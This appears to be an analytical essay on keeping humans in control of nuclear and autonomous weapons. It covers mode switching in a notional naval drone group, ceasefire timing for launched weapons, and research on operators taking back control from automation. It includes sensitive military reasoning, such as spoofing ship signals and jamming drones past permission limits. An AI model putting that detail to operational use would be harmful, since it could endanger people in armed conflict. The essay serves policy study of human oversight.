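Several nuclear states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US–China statement is narrower because it covers only the decision, not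 the warnings and advice that lead to it.

Russia does not appear to have made an equally specific promise. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was designed to allow retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers have described it as semi-automatic, with a small crew in a bunker making the final decision, though accounts differ. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic" strike if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The word may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a computer that launches missiles.

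A system like Perimeter, which is meant to deter war, could make a crisis either safer or more dangerous. Leaders who know that their forces can retaliate without them have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But if the system wrongly registers them as dead, it could help start a war.

These promises are policy statements that governments can change and outsiders cannot easily check. They also allow a great deal of automation. RAND (2020) points out in a separate paper that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation. Johnson argues that such tools would be fundamentally destabilising if they replaced human critical thinking and empathy. A president who had ten minutes to decide and saw only a computer's summary would be in the loop but might have little basis for disagreeing with it. The American promise about "informing" decisions would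 mean more if it required a person to compare raw data from at least two independent sensors.

Human control can also end at launch. RAND describes Status-6, a planned Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and avoid defences on its own. At that speed, a 7,000 km journey would take almost three days. If the war ended in that time, the government that launched the drone might be unable to contact it under water and call it back.

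Nuclear states can also deal with short warning times by making a quick decision less necessary. Missile submarines that are hard to find can retaliate days after an attack, so a leader who receives a warning can wait for proof. This works only while the submarines stay hidden and can still receive orders. If better sensors and underwater drones made them easier to find, leaders would again be under pressure to launch before they were sure.

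## Changing the mode as a conflict rises or falls

Plans that give machines more control in some conditions than in others assume that forces can change the mode in time, and in both directions. This is a common problem, and a nuclear-armed underwater drone that its government cannot call back after a war is an extreme case. People have to notice that conditions have changed, authorise the new mode, and get the order to every weapon, including those already launched. When the danger passes, people have to take back work they may not have done for months.

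Suppose a naval group has three crewed warships, ten armed drones and two armed underwater vehicles. While it patrols a busy strait, software steers the uncrewed vehicles and reports other ships, but people make every decision about using force. Then war breaks out, most merchant ships leave, and the group switches to machine-led attacks on enemy warships. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, and the merchant ships start to return.

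### Noticing the change and authorising the switch

In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, proposes that machines recognise changed conditions and suggest a response, and that people and machines decide together whether to adopt it. Only people would decide to stop fighting before the planned end. He presents these ideas as hypotheses and expects some of them to prove wrong.

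Software could count merchant ships in the strait faster than a person could, but radar can't detect a ceasefire, which is an agreement between governments. The counts can also be wrong, because merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio and an enemy can fake these signals. If attacks stopped automatically when traffic returned, the enemy could easily stop them by faking that traffic.

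A single threshold can also make the mode change so often that crews lose track of it. If the group allowed machine-led attacks whenever fewer than 20 merchant ships were in the area, a count that wavered between 18 and 22 would change the mode repeatedly. Thermostats avoid this problem by switching on and off at different temperatures. The group could likewise permit machine-led attacks only when the count fell below 10 and withdraw permission when it rose above 20.

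Who may switch modes should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A senior commander should approve any loosening of control, because loosening it by mistake can kill a merchant crew. Any watch officer should be able to tighten control, since a mistake then usually means a missed target. American air-defence doctrine has generally followed this pattern, letting local commanders impose a stricter weapons control status than the one in force, but not a looser one. In missile defence, however, tightening control can also be disastrous, because a ship can be lost if someone wrongly switches off its gun.

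Every unit must also receive and apply the order. If each of the group's 15 ships and vehicles independently does so correctly 98% of the time, all 15 will do so about 74% of the time (0.98¹⁵). In roughly one switch in four, at least one ship or vehicle would stay in the old mode.

Hinote describes a similar fault in an imagined defence of Taiwan, where two command posts each believe they have taken charge. A missile unit receives conflicting requests to fire, its software rejects both, and the rejections alert the posts to the error. A drone still in attack mode after a ceasefire might give no warning until it attacked. Each unit should therefore report its current mode, and the commander should treat a missing report as a sign that the change of mode has failed.

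### Weapons already launched

Even with perfectly trained crews, lost messages would make returning control to humans more dangerous than handing it to the machine. A weapon that does not receive an order to loosen control stays under the stricter rules and may miss a target, but one that does not receive an order to tighten control may keep attacking.

Suppose the governments agree at 16:00 to stop firing at 18:00.

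| Weapon | How the change reaches it | Latest possible attack if nobody planned ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun on automatic | The watch officer switches it over | Seconds after the officer acts |
| Eight drones in radio contact | Radio order | A minute or two after the order |
| Two jammed drones, launched at 15:45 with permission to attack for three hours | Permission runs out | 18:45 |
| Two underwater vehicles that surface every six hours, most recently at 15:30 | Radio order when they next surface | 21:30 |
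| Missile fired at 17:50 at a ship 200 km away, flying at 250 m/s | Possibly nothing can reach it | 18:03 |

The weapons in the last three rows would break the ceasefire even if every person obeyed it. Missiles are the easiest to deal with, since the captain can stop firing them before it begins. For the other weapons, someone has to limit the risk before launch by making permission to attack expire unless an operator renews it. An enemy can disarm drones with a 30-minute limit by jamming them for that long, but drones with a six-hour limit might attack a returning merchant ship hours after the fighting stops.

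Navies faced versions of this problem long before computers. The treaty that ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States gave ships off most of the North American coast 12 days after ratification to stop taking prizes, and ships in the most distant seas 120 days. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. A similar limit for searching drones would be easy to write, but governments that value those drones mainly because they keep working when jammed would probably object to a one-hour limit.

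Units that have lost contact might instead infer what the others are doing. McDowell and colleagues imagine an army major whose communications are jammed and whose software predicts which plan neighbouring units will choose. Sensors would then show within five to ten minutes whether the units were acting together. This method might help a cut-off ship join an attack, but it would be a poor way to detect a ceasefire, because a lull in fighting could mean either that the war has stopped or that the enemy is reloading.

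### Fixed levels, mixed initiative and coactive design

The design of shared control also affects how easily a force can switch modes. With fixed levels of automation, as on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, someone decides in advance which tasks belong to people and which to machines. For example, drones might search while an officer approves each attack, until a commander orders another level.

With mixed initiative, either the human or the machine may take over a task when better placed to do it. For example, software could take over spacing a group of drones while their operator examines an unidentified ship, and the operator could later take the task back.

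Coactive design is meant to let people and machines observe, predict and direct each other's actions. For example, a drone would show the operator which ship it was going to inspect, and the operator could send it elsewhere. The drone could also request help if spray covered its camera.

*Orchestrating Humans and Non-Human Teammates to Counter Security Threats* (Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker, 2023) argues that fixed levels suit simple, stable settings, where planners can divide the tasks beforehand. In complex, changing settings, planners can't foresee every task, so people and machines need the constant feedback that coactive design provides. But it also warns that mixed initiative and coactive design may at first be too reactive for urgent tasks. That is a serious limitation for large-scale combat, which is often complex, changing and urgent at once.

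The argument rests on theory and on workshops with military officers, not on tests. The workshops covered F-35 fighters working with drones called loyal wingmen against enemy air defences. Complexity meant the number of radars, launchers and command posts, and change meant how much the threat from enemy fighters varied. The researchers rated how well each design would coordinate the team and how much planning, communication and equipment it would need.

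| Setting | Fixed levels | Mixed initiative | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | High coordination, medium cost | Very high coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, high cost |
| High complexity | High coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |
| Rapid change | Medium coordination, high cost | High coordination, high cost | Medium coordination, medium cost |

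These ratings support only part of the argument. Mixed initiative equals or beats the other designs on coordination in every row, while coactive design never rates above medium. Coactive design's advantage in difficult settings is its lower cost. In *Exploring human-autonomy teaming methods in challenging environments*, Stensrud, Mikkelsen and Valaker (2024) call the ratings preliminary and recommend experiments and simulations.

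They also suggest combining the designs, which would make sense for the naval group. Mixed initiative is reasonable for steering and searching, where an unnoticed handover usually does little harm. Authority to attack should stay at a set level until an explicit order changes it, so that the crew always knows who holds that authority.

### Taking over after passive monitoring

People who have only been watching a machine are often slow to take over from it. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed this in 1995 with a navigation task in which participants used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, until it failed. Those with a poorer understanding of the situation took longer to make decisions afterwards. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that participants had gone from working out answers themselves to passively processing the machine's. Giving people more control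 while the system worked reduced the problem.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, to measure how outcomes varied with the degree of automation. A positive figure means that the outcome tended to rise with automation.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with more automation |
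|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed, and then made recovery harder. Specialists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The correlations measure how consistently the results point one way, not the size of the effects, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%. In the nine studies of recovery, more automation made it worse in five, had no clear relationship with it in three and improved it in one. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which put 30 people through several failures, was one of the three with no clear relationship.

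Onnasch and colleagues found the sharpest trade-off when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that spanned this change, more automation correlated with better normal performance (+0.68) and worse recovery (−0.90). Only two of the six seem to have measured recovery, so the second figure is weaker evidence. Still, it gives commanders a reason to keep people choosing targets if those people may later have to do the whole job.

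*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides similar evidence. Twelve professional pilots flew a simulated mission in which the computer found and identified targets. They responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the whole attack was automatic. This suggests that approving attacks can help keep a pilot engaged, although the experiment measured alertness and not recovery from a failure.

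Driving research gives a rough idea of the delay when a person takes over from a machine. Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver may need about 15 seconds to take over from a highly automated car and up to 40 seconds to steady it completely. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers 4.5 km in 15 seconds and 12 km in 40. A naval officer's job differs from a driver's, so these figures are only a reason not to expect an instant takeover.

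Recent work has not settled how much attention people lose when automation is on. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, because some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on and others did not. The 2025 West Point experiment tested how cadets used advice, not how they took over a task.

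### From the laboratory to a warship

Most of the experiments behind the lumberjack effect used students, and only three of the 18 used experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the effect.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that features of the simulation, measurements and results weakened this conclusion. *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) answered their criticisms and maintained that the effect may not apply to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory data are a poor basis for predicting how people will perform in complex systems. Balfe's *Impact of Automation*,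 however, reports that a realistic simulation with expert participants supported some of the laboratory findings.

The nuclear study gives good reason to doubt that experienced crews will suffer as much as students do. It does not show that they will recover well in combat, where an enemy may have caused the failure and may attack during the recovery. Training could also change the result. None of the 18 experiments let participants practise a failure beforehand, but a navy could easily give its crews that practice.

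Laboratory sessions also usually last minutes or hours and end in a sudden failure, while the naval group might use machine-led attacks for weeks or years before a ceasefire and then receive notice of the change. The experiments may therefore exaggerate the surprise and miss most of the gradual loss of skill.

### The return to human control

Skills fade when people stop using them, and experienced people leave. If a third of a ship's operators left each year and their replacements learned only the wartime system, about 44% of the crew would still have peacetime experience after two years. The other 56% would be learning human-led control for the first time when the ship returned to it.

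Staff cuts create a different problem, mainly during the fighting. If software like Maven failed during a war, the small team that relied on it could not do the work of the much larger staff it had replaced. After a ceasefire, the team would have far fewer targets to consider, so a small staff might be enough. The loss of skill may matter more at that stage.

Wartime habits can also outlast the conditions that justified them. Suppose 90 of every 100 small boats that approached the group at high speed during the war were hostile, but after the ceasefire only one in 100 is. A crew that still fired at every such boat would be wrong 99 times in 100. Software tuned on wartime traffic could make the same mistake, so handing decisions back to people is not enough if their screens still label the boats as threats.

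Hinote argues that turning off an algorithm that misbehaves in combat and reverting to human-only command would slow the unit and leave it worse off. He thinks people should instead have the tools and training to correct the algorithm while it keeps working. This argument is convincing in the middle of a battle, but much less so after a ceasefire, when slowing attacks is part of the reason for returning to human command.

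Switching off all automation could still be dangerous, because ceasefires break down. The naval group could keep its guns on automatic against low, fast missiles, return all other decisions about force to people, and let software keep searching and steering. The crew would then have time to practise identifying ships again without losing its protection against a surprise attack.

### Crews that switch routinely

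Air-defence units show that switching modes can become an ordinary skill, and they are the best counter-example to the claim that returning control is especially hard. They tighten and loosen their weapons control status as friendly aircraft come and go, sometimes several times a day. The orders are short, the crews rehearse them, and the same people operate the equipment before and after each change.

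Those conditions also limit the comparison. An air-defence crew returns to stricter rules after hours, before its skills have faded, and most of its weapons are still on their launchers. A change of status alters when trained people may fire, but not necessarily who identifies the target. The Patriot shootdowns also show that crews who know their equipment can still trust it too much. The example is therefore more reassuring for the group's guns than for its underwater vehicles or for staff who have spent a year approving a computer's plans.

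A navy could make the longer return more like the daily one by practising it during the war. Ballas (1992) studied cockpit automation in which a computer takes over one task when another becomes harder, and the pilot resumes it when the difficulty falls. Pilots find it hard to resume a task they perform only intermittently, so the research focused on designing displays that make the return smoother. The naval group could run one watch in five under human-led rules whenever the threat allowed, using displays that showed what the software had been doing. It could also hold surprise ceasefire drills with unarmed drones and record how long the last vehicle took to confirm that it had stopped.
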